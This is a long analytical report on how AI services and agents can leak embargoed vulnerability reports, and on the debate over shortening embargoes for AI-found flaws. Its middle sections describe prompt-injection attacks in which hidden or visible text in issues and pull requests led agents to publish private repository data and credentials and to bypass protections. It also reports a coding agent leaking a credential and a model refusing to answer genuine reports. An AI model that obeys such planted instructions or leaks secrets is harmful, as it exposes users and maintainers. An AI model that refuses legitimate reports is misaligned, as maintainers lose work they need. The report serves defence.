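Faisal (2026) explains in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that Together AI had collected prompts in June and July for software testing and kept them in a private store. One of its coding agents then put a credential for that store into a public code repository, and somebody used it to download the samples, including five of the decoys. If a maintainer's report had been among those samples, it would have leaked because of an agent that had no part in handling it. Together AI has since made ZDR the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

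The NEAR AI intruder got in through a vulnerability in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the company's models. The intruder could have observed requests, including those made in NEAR AI's "confidential mode", but the company found no sign that anyone had taken stored private conversations. The company did lose chat histories from 18 agents on an older system.

MiniMax says it found no sign of prompts or answers reaching third parties, apart from its system opening the addresses. Opening them could still matter for a vulnerability report, because researchers often link to a demonstration file or a private copy of the code, and some documents open for anyone who has the address. Dragos saw related behaviour in its own test. A program tried to copy private code repositories that Dragos had mentioned in its prompts, but only after prompts to the unnamed Chinese lab's models.

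### What the decoys could not detect

Dragos tested for people and programs that use what they read. A thief who tries a stolen AWS key can be detected. Copying a vulnerability report and building an exploit in private produces no such signal, so the test could have missed the kind of reader a maintainer fears most.

None of the known thieves seems to have been looking for vulnerabilities. The attackers in the largest breach wanted cloud accounts, and whoever downloaded Together AI's samples searched them for credentials. There is good evidence that outsiders have read prompts in bulk, but no public evidence that any of them found an embargoed report and used it. This is only modestly reassuring, because a thief who has copied all of a provider's traffic can search it again later and could cheaply use an AI model to pick out the security reports.

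The results can't be used to rank providers either. Dragos named none of the companies it caught, and an absence of alarms is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If Dragos had sent 1,000 prompts to one provider and nobody had touched a decoy, the leak rate would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, assuming each prompt ran the same independent risk. But the largest breach took everything for short periods, and 1,000 prompts sent outside those periods would have missed it. It's also unclear how far results from hosting companies and resellers apply to an AI developer that runs its own models.

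Dragos sells security services and has an interest in alarming its customers, but public admissions from several providers make it hard to dismiss the main findings on those grounds.

### Contracts, local models and redaction

A no-retention contract would have kept a report out of Together AI's test samples if the company had applied it there. Such a contract would not stop an intruder from reading requests as they arrive, and it binds only the company that signed it. The settings are also easy to misread. On OpenRouter, a customer who turns off training excludes providers that train on prompts, but not those that only store them. A separate setting, off by default, excludes providers that may store data, and another restricts a request to zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoints.

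Using fewer companies helps more reliably. Dragos recommends using the model provider directly, which it calls the smallest exposure available, or at least choosing the provider by hand and checking that the privacy settings change where requests go. For a maintainer who wants a cloud model's help with an embargoed fix, a direct account with a no-retention agreement seems a reasonable minimum. The provider still receives the embargoed information, and the reporter ought to know that.

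Running the model locally removes the provider, which is why Bachmeyer insisted on it. Free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp can run open models on an ordinary computer, but Ollama also offers a cloud mode, so a maintainer has to check that the model is local. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists for this purpose costs $6,950. Dragos thinks self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work. Handling a report of an unpatched vulnerability in widely used software is surely work of that kind.

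A model that fits on a small machine will generally be weaker than the best cloud models, and may miss a second place where the same mistake occurs. PHP's developers could not risk that with PHP2Shell. For a simple repair like Framelet's, which needs one check on a number, a weaker model may be good enough. A team that runs a shared model server also has to secure it, and the server software can have flaws of its own, as SGLang did. A local agent with web search can still send the name of the faulty function to a search company.

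Redaction works well for passwords and keys, which the model doesn't need, but badly for vulnerabilities. The secret in Framelet's report is that the library uses the width in the file without checking it, and a model can't write the fix without that information. Removing the project's name achieves little if the code is public and searchable. In the CyberGym benchmark, the descriptions that helped agents had a median length of 24 words, and it would be hard to ask a useful question in much less. The developer could ask something more general, such as how to check an image's dimensions safely, and then write the patch by hand. Links to demonstrations and private code are still worth removing, since several providers' systems open the links they find.

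Some governments have forbidden their own staff from sending embargoed reports to AI services. Taiwan's guidelines of October 2023 bar officials from giving generative AI any information not yet cleared for release, which includes embargoed reports. The guidelines allow the use of models deployed on the government's own premises, depending on how the material is classified, once someone has confirmed that the environment is secure.

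Dragos also advises developers to plant decoys in their own prompts. A security team could do the same with its reports by putting a different decoy link in each vendor's copy. If someone outside the group opened one, the team would know which copy had leaked and wouldn't have to consider whether the outsider had found the flaw independently. This would raise false alarms because vendors' own mail filters and AI agents also open links. It would also miss anyone who read the report without opening the link.

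## Bug reports that give orders to the agent reading them

An agent can leak an embargoed report even if nobody breaks into the company that runs the model. Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on in the same stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. Private bug trackers are especially exposed because they store text from strangers next to secrets.

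*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent can read private data, it reads text that the attacker controls, and it can send information out. A triage agent on a private bug tracker meets the first two conditions as soon as it starts work, so whether an attacker can steal anything depends mostly on what the agent can send and to whom.

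An agent with no internet access may still be able to leak information by posting replies in the tracker, since people can normally read the replies to their own reports. An agent that asks reporters for missing details could therefore pass one reporter's secret to another. At PHP, a person checks each analysis before the reporter hears about it, which largely prevents such leaks. Agents can also leak information through web tools. HiddenLayer's *Data Exfiltration through Web Search Tool* (2025) describes how the coding assistant Qodo Gen could send a key from a developer's files to an outside server just by opening a web page.

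### Public issues and private repositories

On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, anyone with an account can open an issue (a public bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). An agent that reads these for a project's owner may also have the owner's access to private repositories.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack on Claude 4 Opus through GitHub's official connector for AI models. An account owner asked Claude to look at the open issues in a public repository, one of which contained an attacker's instructions. Claude followed them, read the owner's private repositories and put what it found in a public pull request. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

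The software asked the user to approve each action by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The connector itself was not faulty, so GitHub could not solve the problem by patching it. Willison pointed out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this one connector supplied all three conditions for theft.

More than a year later, the same weakness turned up in GitHub's Agentic Workflows product. *GitLost* (Levi) describes how an outsider could get data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in one of its public ones. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents had read access across the whole organisation. It dates the disclosure to July 2026 and mentions no confirmed attack. The same month, *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reported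 a similar problem on Microsoft's Azure DevOps platform, where the agent acted with the developer's own permissions.

### Three agents that gave up their credentials

On 15 April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published attacks on three widely used agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent (Guan, 2026, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*). All three ran in GitHub Actions, a service that can start a program automatically when, for example, somebody opens an issue. Guan took over Anthropic's agent with the title of a pull request, and Google's with the title of an issue and the comments below it. A maintainer had to assign the issue to Copilot, but the instructions were in a part of the text that GitHub does not display, so the maintainer would have seen only a harmless request.

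The agents published API keys for Claude and Gemini, GitHub access tokens and potentially any other secret that a project had made available to them. The attacker could read these in comments and in a file attached to a new pull request. GitHub had further protected Copilot by removing sensitive values from part of the agent's environment, scanning outgoing code for credentials and blocking most network connections, but Guan got past all three protections. The network block was of limited use because the agent had to send its work to GitHub, where the attacker could collect the credentials.

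Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025. It rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid a bounty of $100. It also blocked a command Guan used, although Guan points out that another command does the same job. In its revised documentation, Anthropic tells projects to use the tool only on pull requests they trust, as quoted in Lyons (2026), *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*. Google paid $1,337. GitHub at first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then reopened it and paid $500 in March 2026.

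None of the companies assigned a CVE ID or published an advisory, and none answered Lyons's questions, so their reasons are partly guesswork. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* attributes the silence to the lack of an agreed way to disclose such flaws, which come from how a model treats text and have only partial fixes. The companies' replies to Guan fit this explanation. Anthropic said its tool was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and GitHub called the exposure an "architectural limitation". Advisories usually identify a safe version, and there may not have been a safe version of these tools.

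This does not seem a good enough reason to say nothing. Guan knew that some users had pinned an older version, and many organisations find outdated software with tools that look for CVE IDs. Those users were in much the same position as Microsoft's customers in 2013, who did not know they had a special reason to update. A vulnerability in an agent can get a CVE ID when the fault is in ordinary code. HiddenLayer lists two from September 2026 for Mistral Vibe, a coding agent that ran some commands without proper permission checks.

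Guan's three agents were not unusual. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 112,568 automated GitHub workflows and found 4,174 that an outsider could hijack through an agent, usually to steal credentials. The researchers tested copies with made-up secrets, so the figure counts workflows that were open to a determined attacker, not workflows that had been attacked. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) described how taking over the agent that labels issues for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could be a step towards tampering with a Codex release.

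### Vulnerability reports as the target

Most of these attacks took credentials or code. The documented case closest to the theft of an embargoed vulnerability is Legit Security's 2025 demonstration, *CamoLeak*. A researcher hid instructions in a pull request, and another user asked Copilot Chat, GitHub's AI assistant, about the pull request. Using that user's permissions, Copilot read the description of a zero-day in a private project and sent it to the researcher through invisible images that the user's browser loaded while displaying the answer. GitHub had turned off images in Copilot Chat by 14 August, which fixed the flaw.

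The researcher chose the target, and the "zero-day" may well have been written for the demonstration. The demonstration still shows that an assistant can find a vulnerability report in a private project and pass it to an outsider. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes a similar, earlier attack on the assistant of GitLab, a GitHub competitor. The researchers stole private code and wrote that the same method could reach a confidential issue about a zero-day, but they did not demonstrate this. GitLab has since stopped the assistant from displaying images from outside addresses.

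Real attackers seem to have had other aims. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports a search of about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. The search found 43 attacks, 17 of them on triage agents. Nineteen attacks sought secrets such as access tokens, 16 tried to make the agent do some other job, and eight tried to forge the agent's verdict. One attack, from July 2026, targeted the agent that looks for duplicate issues in Google's Gemini CLI project. A maintainer would have seen an ordinary bug report, but hidden text told the agent to copy the project's access token to a place where a later step might publish it.

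None of the 43 attacks seems to have targeted vulnerability reports. But Nakibly and Babo searched only public text, so they would have missed an attack inside a private tracker. Some attackers may also have ultimately wanted reports, since a stolen token gives access to whatever its permissions cover. There is good evidence that an attacker could steal an embargoed report by prompt injection, but no public case of this happening.

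### How well the defences work

Nakibly and Babo tested the 43 attacks on five current models acting as the targeted agents. The models could ask to run commands or post comments, but the test only recorded these requests. Four of the models never followed an attacker's instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, followed eight of the 43, or 19%. Seven of the eight were attacks on triage agents. Luna followed half of the attempts to forge a verdict but only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. This is worrying for triage because a project that runs an agent on every new report has good reason to choose a small, cheap model.

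The stronger models' resistance also had a drawback. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, and in six cases it gave none even after Nakibly and Babo removed the hidden text. A genuine report on a private tracker could go unread for the same reason, since vulnerability reports are full of attack code and hostile-looking text. Filters have a similar problem. When Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for typical attack phrases, 116 of the 123 candidates they reviewed were false alarms. In 29 of those, someone had quoted an attack while reporting a vulnerability or discussing security.

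Forty-three failed attacks do not prove that a model is safe. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, that chance could still be as high as 7%. At a 2% chance, an attacker who filed 35 reports would have about even odds of succeeding at least once. The 43 attacks had also not been refined against these models. When attackers adapt to a defence, they succeed more than 85% of the time, according to a January 2026 review of 78 studies that The Next Web cites. That figure covers older models and different tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the 19%. It is probably the better guide for a tracker with valuable secrets, because someone who wants an unpatched vulnerability in widely used software can keep trying.

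Removing hidden text stopped all eight attacks that had worked on Luna. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing it only from what outsiders write, because many projects use hidden notes to coordinate their own agents. On a private tracker, this would remove little useful text, since reporters rarely need to hide anything from the maintainers. Removing hidden text doesn't stop visible instructions, such as the pull-request title used to take over Anthropic's agent.

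Scanning what an agent sends out works better for credentials than for vulnerabilities, because an access token has a recognisable format, while a sentence saying that Framelet, the invented image library, does not check an image's width looks like any other sentence about software. GitHub (2025) introduced a check for credentials in the requests that agents make through its connector, initially only for public repositories.

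The more dependable defences do not rely on the model's judgement. In one *GitInject* (2026) test, an attack on an access token could not work against one agent because its setup never saved the token to disk. *GitInject* also recommends that some agents accept requests only from a project's own members. Guan advises giving an agent only the tools and secrets its job requires, as one would with a new employee.

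This advice is easier to follow for credentials than for vulnerability reports. A triage agent doesn't need a token that changes code, but it does need to read the reports, and a security team can't refuse reports from strangers. The team can still decide how many reports the agent sees at once and whether the agent can send anything out.

### Looking for duplicates among 200 reports

Suppose Framelet's private tracker holds 200 reports when a hostile one arrives, and an agent must check whether it duplicates any of them. The table compares three ways of setting up the agent, assuming the hostile report takes it over.

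| What the agent can do | Existing reports that one hostile submission could expose | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Search the whole tracker and reply to reporters | 200 | Nothing |
| Read one report per session and fill in a short form | 0 | Duplicates that describe the same fault differently |
| Read the whole tracker, with no way to send anything out; a person checks the result | 0, if the person passes nothing on | Automatic replies, web searches and some of a maintainer's time |

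With full access, the agent could collect all 200 reports and put them in a reply to the attacker. At 500 words each, they would total 100,000 words, which many current models can read in one go. The agent could also expose reports that arrive after the attack, because the hostile report stays in the tracker and the agent may read it again when it checks the next report for duplicates. Closing the hostile report might not help. When Nakibly and Babo checked on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, some of them in issues that maintainers had closed.

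Invariant Labs recommends restricting an agent to one repository per session. That would have prevented the leak in its demonstration, but it would not help Framelet if all 200 reports are in the same repository.

A limit of one report per session is much stricter. The agent reads each report with no memory of the others and fills in a form with the affected function, the type of flaw and the kind of input that triggers it. An ordinary program then compares the forms. The hostile report exposes nothing because the only report in its session is the attacker's own. But one person may report Framelet's false width as a crash while opening a file, and another may report it as a corrupted thumbnail. Their forms might not match, and the program would then miss the shared cause, which is one of the main things a model is used to recognise.

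Having the agent compare the new report with one old report per session would still expose all 200 reports, because the hostile text would enter 200 sessions and each could leak a report. The program could use the forms to pick the five most similar reports and have the agent compare only those, which would limit the exposure from one submission to five reports. An attacker could still describe a different part of Framelet each time, and 40 submissions might be enough to cover the whole tracker.

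The forms need some protection too. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) covers 1,033 AI-assisted actions and describes how hostile text can pass through a model's output into a later script. Framelet could reduce this risk by having the agent choose from fixed lists instead of writing free text.

For most teams, an agent that can read reports but can't send anything out seems the best of the three options. It can compare all the reports in full and show a maintainer the number of the likely duplicate with a short reason. It can't open demonstrations that reporters link to, so the maintainer has to fetch them. The checking should be manageable for a team like PHP's, which closed about one report a day last summer and autumn.

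The zero in the table depends on details that are easy to get wrong. In Legit Security's attacks on Copilot Chat and GitLab Duo, displaying the answer was enough to send the data, so the maintainer should see plain text with no images or links. The maintainer also has to read the agent's reason before quoting any of it in a reply, because a hostile report could have led the agent to include details from someone else's report. People get careless about such checks, as they do when they choose "Always Allow". An agent that returned only a report number would leave less room for this mistake, but the maintainer would have to open both reports to see whether they match. Unless the team ran the model itself, the company that runs it would still receive all 200 reports.

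A hostile report can do harm without exposing anything. It could lead the agent to dismiss a genuine report as a duplicate or not a vulnerability, which would help an attacker already exploiting the flaw. Luna followed forged verdicts more often than instructions to steal secrets. A team that checks only the reports its agent marks as serious would miss this, so someone also has to check the rejected ones.

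Even the answer "duplicate" reveals that Framelet already has a report of that flaw, so an attacker could send in guesses and learn which were right. This works against human triagers too, but it is much easier against an agent that replies within seconds. Framelet could send every reporter the same acknowledgement and withhold the verdict until the fix is out, but honest reporters would then wait weeks to learn that someone else had reported the flaw first.

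## The proposal to shorten or end embargoes for vulnerabilities found with AI

Limits on what an agent can read or send don't stop someone else from finding the same flaw with their own model. In 2026, some open-source maintainers decided that this happens often enough to make embargoes on flaws found with AI mostly a waste of time. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, went furthest. Since May, their guidance has been to treat any bug found with AI as already public.

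### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

On 29 April 2026 the security firm Theori published Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that lets anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Theori's AI tool found it in roughly an hour of scanning, according to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026). The researcher Hyunwoo Kim then reported two related flaws in Linux's networking code, together known as Dirty Frag. Linux keeps copies of recently read files in memory. Dirty Frag lets a user alter the copy of a file they are only supposed to read, such as the list of accounts, and every program that opens the file afterwards gets the altered version.

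Kim sent both flaws to the kernel's private security list on 29 and 30 April, as Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* confirms. The patches appeared on a public mailing list at the same time, because that is where Linux developers review networking changes. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat reconstructed most of the timeline below in *Dirty Frag*. The times on 7 May come from Openwall (2026), which keeps records for linux-distros, the private list where Linux distributors hear about flaws early.

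| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April | Kim reports one flaw privately; a patch for it goes to the public list |
| 30 April | Kim reports the other flaw, and a patch for that goes to the public list too |
| Nine hours later | Kuan-Ting Chen independently reports the flaw of 30 April |
| 4 May | Chen posts a different patch for it, using the approach that Linux eventually adopts |
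| 7 May, 15:01 | Kim tells the distributors, under a five-day embargo |
| 7 May | An outsider publishes an exploit |
| 7 May, 18:59 | Kim publishes a full account and a working exploit |
| 8 May | One fix reaches the main Linux code; the other flaw still has none |

The distributors got just under four hours of secrecy instead of five days. Kim had agreed with the maintainers to publish everything if somebody else revealed the flaw. AlmaLinux released updated kernels that day, but most other distributions did not.

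Some people assumed that a distributor had leaked the secret. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026), the researcher who had built an exploit from the public fix, denied this and reported no contact with anyone on the private list. James (2026) welcomed the correction there and thought it showed how quickly people can now turn a fix into an exploit. The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug* reported that nobody knew who Kim's "unrelated third party" was, so it may have been someone other than SiCk. Nobody needed a leak to write an exploit, though, because the public patches had named the faulty functions and described the missing safeguard a week before the distributors were told.

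Dirty Frag is weak evidence about AI, because SiCk describes reading the change and recognising the problem, and doesn't mention a model. Much of the damage came from the patch being public before linux-distros was told, an order that the kernel's own rules encourage. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* strongly recommends that reporters not contact linux-distros until the maintainers have accepted a fix, partly because the distributors' embargo period starts with the first message, whether or not a fix exists. For networking code, the patch has usually been on a public list for days by the time it is accepted.

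### Quiet fixes and long embargoes

*AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (Kaufman, 2026) describes two rival approaches to handling vulnerabilities. Most of the industry practises coordinated disclosure, often with a 90-day limit. Many Linux developers instead treat a security bug like any other bug. They fix it in public as fast as they can, without drawing attention to it, and hope nobody notices the fix among so many other changes. Kim's disclosure of Dirty Frag combined the two approaches, since the fix was public but its importance was kept secret.

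Kaufman thinks AI is undermining both habits. A model can cheaply check every public change for signs of a security fix. Kaufman gave the Dirty Frag fix to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and asked whether it looked like a security patch. All three identified it as one. Given only the changed code, without the usual explanation, Gemini rated it as definitely a security patch, GPT as probably one, and Claude as probably not. As Kaufman points out, this was one run per model with no control group, so it doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms.

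False alarms matter a lot to someone who has to follow up each one, and their share depends on how common security fixes are. Suppose a model flags 90% of security fixes and 5% of ordinary changes. If one change in 100 is a security fix, only 15% of the flagged changes are security fixes, compared with 67% if one in ten is. Kaufman argues, without giving numbers, that there are now so many security fixes that reading the changes has become much more worthwhile. That would be true even if the models had stopped improving.

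Long embargoes work less well now that so many groups are scanning the same software, because somebody else may find the flaw within the 90 days. Kaufman argues that embargoes can even increase the risk, because they make a fix seem less urgent and limit who can work on it. Kaufman tentatively favours very short embargoes that get shorter over time, with AI helping defenders to use the few days they have.

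### The case for treating AI-found flaws as public

Others wanted no embargo at all. Jacob Bachmeyer had said in April that people should treat such flaws as already public, and he gave a fuller argument a month later in Stanley's thread on the oss-security list. He argued that working in secret takes effort and can delay the patch, and that it doesn't keep the flaw from an attacker who has already run the same tool. The maintainer can't find out whether one has, because an attacker wouldn't send in a duplicate report as an honest finder would. Bachmeyer concluded that projects should refuse the embargo and fix the flaw in public.

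Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, had told Stanley that embargoes "now play against security". Tarreau removes unneeded details from the description of a fix, then merges the fix and releases it. Tarreau also doubts that attackers need the best models, because a determined attacker can run a small model several times. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* provides some support for this, quoting a test by the security company Aisle. All eight small open models in the test detected a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had presented as a leading find of its Mythos model. But Aisle had already isolated the relevant code, and finding the right code is a large part of the work in a program the size of Linux.

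On 8 May, the day after the Dirty Frag embargo collapsed, Tarreau proposed a new passage for the kernel's guidance, which Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, approved. Under this passage, anyone who used AI to identify a bug "must treat it as public". The stated reason is that several researchers systematically find such bugs around the same time, often on the same day.

Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, defended the change while announcing a test version of Linux 7.1. In the statement, reproduced in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026), he wrote that bugs detected with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". He wrote mostly about workload, saying that reports had made the private list almost unmanageable and that people spent their time forwarding them or explaining that someone had fixed the problem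 a month earlier. He added that secrecy led to more duplicate reports because reporters couldn't see each other's.

That is a good reason to move most reports to a public list, even if attackers never find the same bugs, but a weaker reason to publish the occasional serious flaw. According to the Linux kernel documentation, most reports to the security team are ordinary bugs, so a rule that suits them may not suit the dangerous ones.

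Stanley gave similar practical reasons. The number of reports was leading to accidents that broke embargoes early, maintainers resisted giving up AI tools when working on embargoed vulnerabilities, and a public report would let more of the community help. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied to Stanley in May that the maintainers of several projects seemed to agree, and listed the Linux kernel and the DNS servers BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS (programs that translate website names into network addresses).

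The kernel's guidance is milder than its most quoted sentence suggests. Reporters should keep the reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the bug) private and give it to maintainers on request. Anyone unsure whether a bug is a security issue should report it privately. For flaws that aren't public, the kernel security team will still hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, if large organisations need time to test and install it. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, disliked how the guidance on choosing between public and private reporting was spread over several sections and planned to rewrite it.

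Withholding the reproducer protects less than it seems to, because a kernel report must still describe the problem in detail and should name the suspected file and function. That is more information than the short descriptions that helped agents in the CyberGym benchmark. But building an attack is often harder than finding the flaw, and in the ExploitGym tests, agents given both a description and a reproducer usually failed to build one.

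### The case against publishing at once

A vulnerability reporter writing as ROI AI told the list that publication puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers. ROI AI had sent about a dozen reports to OpenStack, the cloud software whose vulnerability team Stanley helps to lead, and objected when the project made a serious one public. ROI AI wrote in Stanley's thread, "I wouldn't have reported it", if it had been clear from the start that the project would do this. ROI AI also described using language models to collect security details that engineers reveal in public bug reports and code reviews. Bachmeyer suspected that the messages came from a program promoting a product, because they were sent from a sales address. But the objection doesn't depend on who made it, since the argument for publication is about attackers who search for flaws, and a public report also informs attackers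 who never searched.

Some of Stanley's colleagues also told Stanley that public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could trivially find the same flaw is like saying that anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money. Finding Copy Fail took only an hour of scanning, which suggests that the time and expense can be small, although Theori used its own tool, which most attackers didn't have.

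Publication can also be hard on volunteers. GNOME (2026), the project behind a popular Linux desktop, called the kernel's policy "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers, who might feel pressured to produce an urgent fix. A maintainer who works on a small program at weekends may take months to fix a published flaw, whereas kernel developers can often merge a fix within days.

Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, gave what is probably the best argument for keeping some coordination. Bagnall wrote in Stanley's thread that language models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit. It therefore matters more that everyone gets the patch at the same time, at least where the threat is opportunistic attackers with little skill. This argument supports a few days of secrecy between finishing a fix and releasing it, but not months of secrecy while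 nobody works on the report. Bagnall also thought the right process might depend on how people install updates. For example, some of Bagnall's colleagues seem to spend all their time planning OpenStack upgrades, while their own computers update curl automatically.

People who expect embargoes to fade can still want some notice before a flaw is published. In mid-May a group called V12 published Fragnesia, a Linux flaw related to Dirty Frag, apparently by posting exploit code online without warning the kernel developers or the distributors. Schaumann (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, accepted that the usefulness of embargoes was "shrinking dramatically" but objected to publishing this way to promote an AI service for finding vulnerabilities.

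Fragnesia also raised doubts about hurried repairs. According to Kim, the fix for Dirty Frag accidentally made the new attack possible, although V12 said that older versions were vulnerable too. If Kim was right, public review of the fix did not prevent the problem. Public work gets more reviewers, according to the kernel's guidance, but they need time to notice mistakes.

### How often a second person finds the flaw

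The argument for publication depends on how often people rediscover a flaw, which researchers had estimated before AI models could search code well. In 2017 the research institute RAND put the rate at about 5.7% a year, using zero-day exploits a private group had kept for its own use. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated that a second party finds 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year. They used records from heavily examined software such as Firefox and Chrome, which probably explains part of the difference.

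There seems to be no comparable study of flaws found with AI, so the 2026 debate relies mainly on what maintainers noticed in the reports they received. Bagnall estimated that people had reported "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs more than once. Lang (2026), of Red Hat's cryptography team, saw several independent groups using language models report the same issue during an embargo. Kroah-Hartman wrote in Stanley's thread that the kernel got duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix. The two PHP reports that arrived on one day in August are consistent with these accounts.

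ROI AI replied that nobody had called any of its reports duplicates. If a third of valid reports were duplicates at OpenStack too, and ROI AI's 12 or so were typical, the chance that none were duplicates would be under 1%. So OpenStack may get fewer duplicates than Samba. But nobody had said the reports were original either, and as Bachmeyer noted, overloaded maintainers often don't reply.

Kaufman's main example of rediscovery is that Kim and Chen reported the same flaw nine hours apart. The faulty code had been in Linux since January 2017, and apparently no one had reported it in more than nine years. But Copy Fail had become public the day before, which gave Linux researchers a reason to look for the same kind of mistake in nearby code. That would explain the close timing whether or not Kim and Chen used AI.

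Duplicate reports are an imperfect measure of what attackers know. They leave out everyone who finds a flaw and doesn't report it, so the true rate of rediscovery must be higher than the rate of duplicate reports. But researchers who want credit or a bounty tend to run the same tools on the same popular projects, while attackers may be looking elsewhere.

### How long a secret would last

If rediscovery and leaks occur independently and at constant rates, the probability that a flaw stays secret through an embargo of *t* years is exp(−(*r* + *L*)*t*), where *r* is the yearly rate at which outsiders rediscover the flaw and *L* is the sum of the recipients' yearly leak rates. RAND's rediscovery figure of 5.7% a year corresponds to an *r* of about 0.059.

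The table gives the chance of rediscovery if nobody leaks. The middle row assumes that Samba's duplicates all arrived within 90 days, which Bagnall didn't say. The last row is only an illustration.

| Assumed rate | Within 14 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's 2017 estimate | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| A third within 90 days | 6% | 13% | 33% |
| 100 times RAND's rate | 20% | 38% | 76% |

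At RAND's rediscovery rate, the risk of rediscovery is a poor reason to shorten a 90-day embargo, and leaks are a bigger worry. If 100 recipients each had a 2% chance of leaking per year, *L* would be about 2, and the chance of a leak would be 7% in 14 days and 39% in 90 days. In the last row, secrecy usually fails before a 90-day embargo ends but usually lasts through a 14-day one.

An embargo can be worth keeping for a while even if an outsider will probably rediscover the flaw before it ends. If outsiders rediscovered flaws at 100 times RAND's rate, a flaw under a 90-day embargo would remain secret for an average of 48 days. Under a 30-day embargo, it would remain secret for an average of about 24 days, and at least one outsider would know about it for the other six. A public report reveals the flaw to everyone on the first day, so if a private fix takes 30 days, a public fix would have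 to be ready within about six days to leave users exposed for less time. It would actually have to be ready sooner, because publication informs every attacker who reads the list, while rediscovery may inform only one honest researcher.

If secrecy doesn't slow the fix, publishing the report early only adds exposure. Bachmeyer and Stanley's case is strong when private handling causes most of the delay, as it may for a kernel bug that somebody could fix in an afternoon, but weak when the repair itself is slow. For example, early publication would not have eliminated all of PHP's ten weeks of work on PHP2Shell.

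### Why shared models break the formula

The formula assumes that discoveries are independent, but they are connected when many people use the same few models. Suppose ten teams search a program, and each has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw. If their results are independent, a team that finds the flaw faces a 61% chance that at least one other team has found it too. If all ten run the same model in the same way and always get the same answer, that chance is 100%.

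The same change makes it less likely that anyone finds the flaw. At least one team finds it 65% of the time when the searches are independent, but only 10% when they are identical. Shared models therefore make it more likely that a flaw found by one team is also known to others, and they leave other flaws hidden until someone uses a different method. An average rediscovery rate for all vulnerabilities, such as RAND's, will be too low for those that a popular model has just found.

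Real searches fall between these extremes. A model can give different answers to the same question, and people give it different tools and instructions. In the CyberGym search, for example, GPT-4.1's and GPT-5's finds partly overlapped.

The rate of rediscovery won't stay constant either. When a company releases a stronger model, many people point it at the same popular programs in the same week, and rediscoveries come in a burst. Flaws that nobody duplicates in that burst are probably harder to find, so their risk of rediscovery falls until the next model comes out. Publishing a similar flaw can also set off a burst, as Copy Fail seems to have done. A rumour can too. Chainguard found a PHP2Shell flaw on the night it received a tip. The risks of leaks and rediscovery are therefore linked, because a small leak sends more people looking.

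A project could set a short embargo at first and extend it only if no one else reports the same vulnerability. CERT/CC already advises vendors to reconsider the disclosure date after a second report. But the lack of a second report is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who found the vulnerability wouldn't report it.

### What projects did next

From 1 August 2026, GNOME cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for every report, whether or not the flaw was found with AI. It explained that reporters rarely disclose their use of AI and that reports made without it had become unusual. Applying one deadline to all reports avoids a weakness in the kernel's rule, under which reporters can get an embargo by not mentioning that they used AI.

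GNOME's maintainers usually fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or didn't fix it at all, so most of the 90 days went unused. Sebastian Pipping objected that 30 days would be hard to meet when several reports arrive together, and hoped that other projects wouldn't copy the change. Coopersmith (2026), in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, answered that very few fixes had arrived between day 31 and day 90, and that most flaws that missed the first month became public unfixed anyway. The new rule makes those flaws public 60 days sooner, but it also lets people outside the project's regular team start on a fix sooner, which GNOME says they sometimes do once a flaw has a CVE ID. The deadline also needs someone to enforce it, and the person who had tracked GNOME's security reports since 2020 planned to stop taking new ones on 1 November and had no successor as of July.

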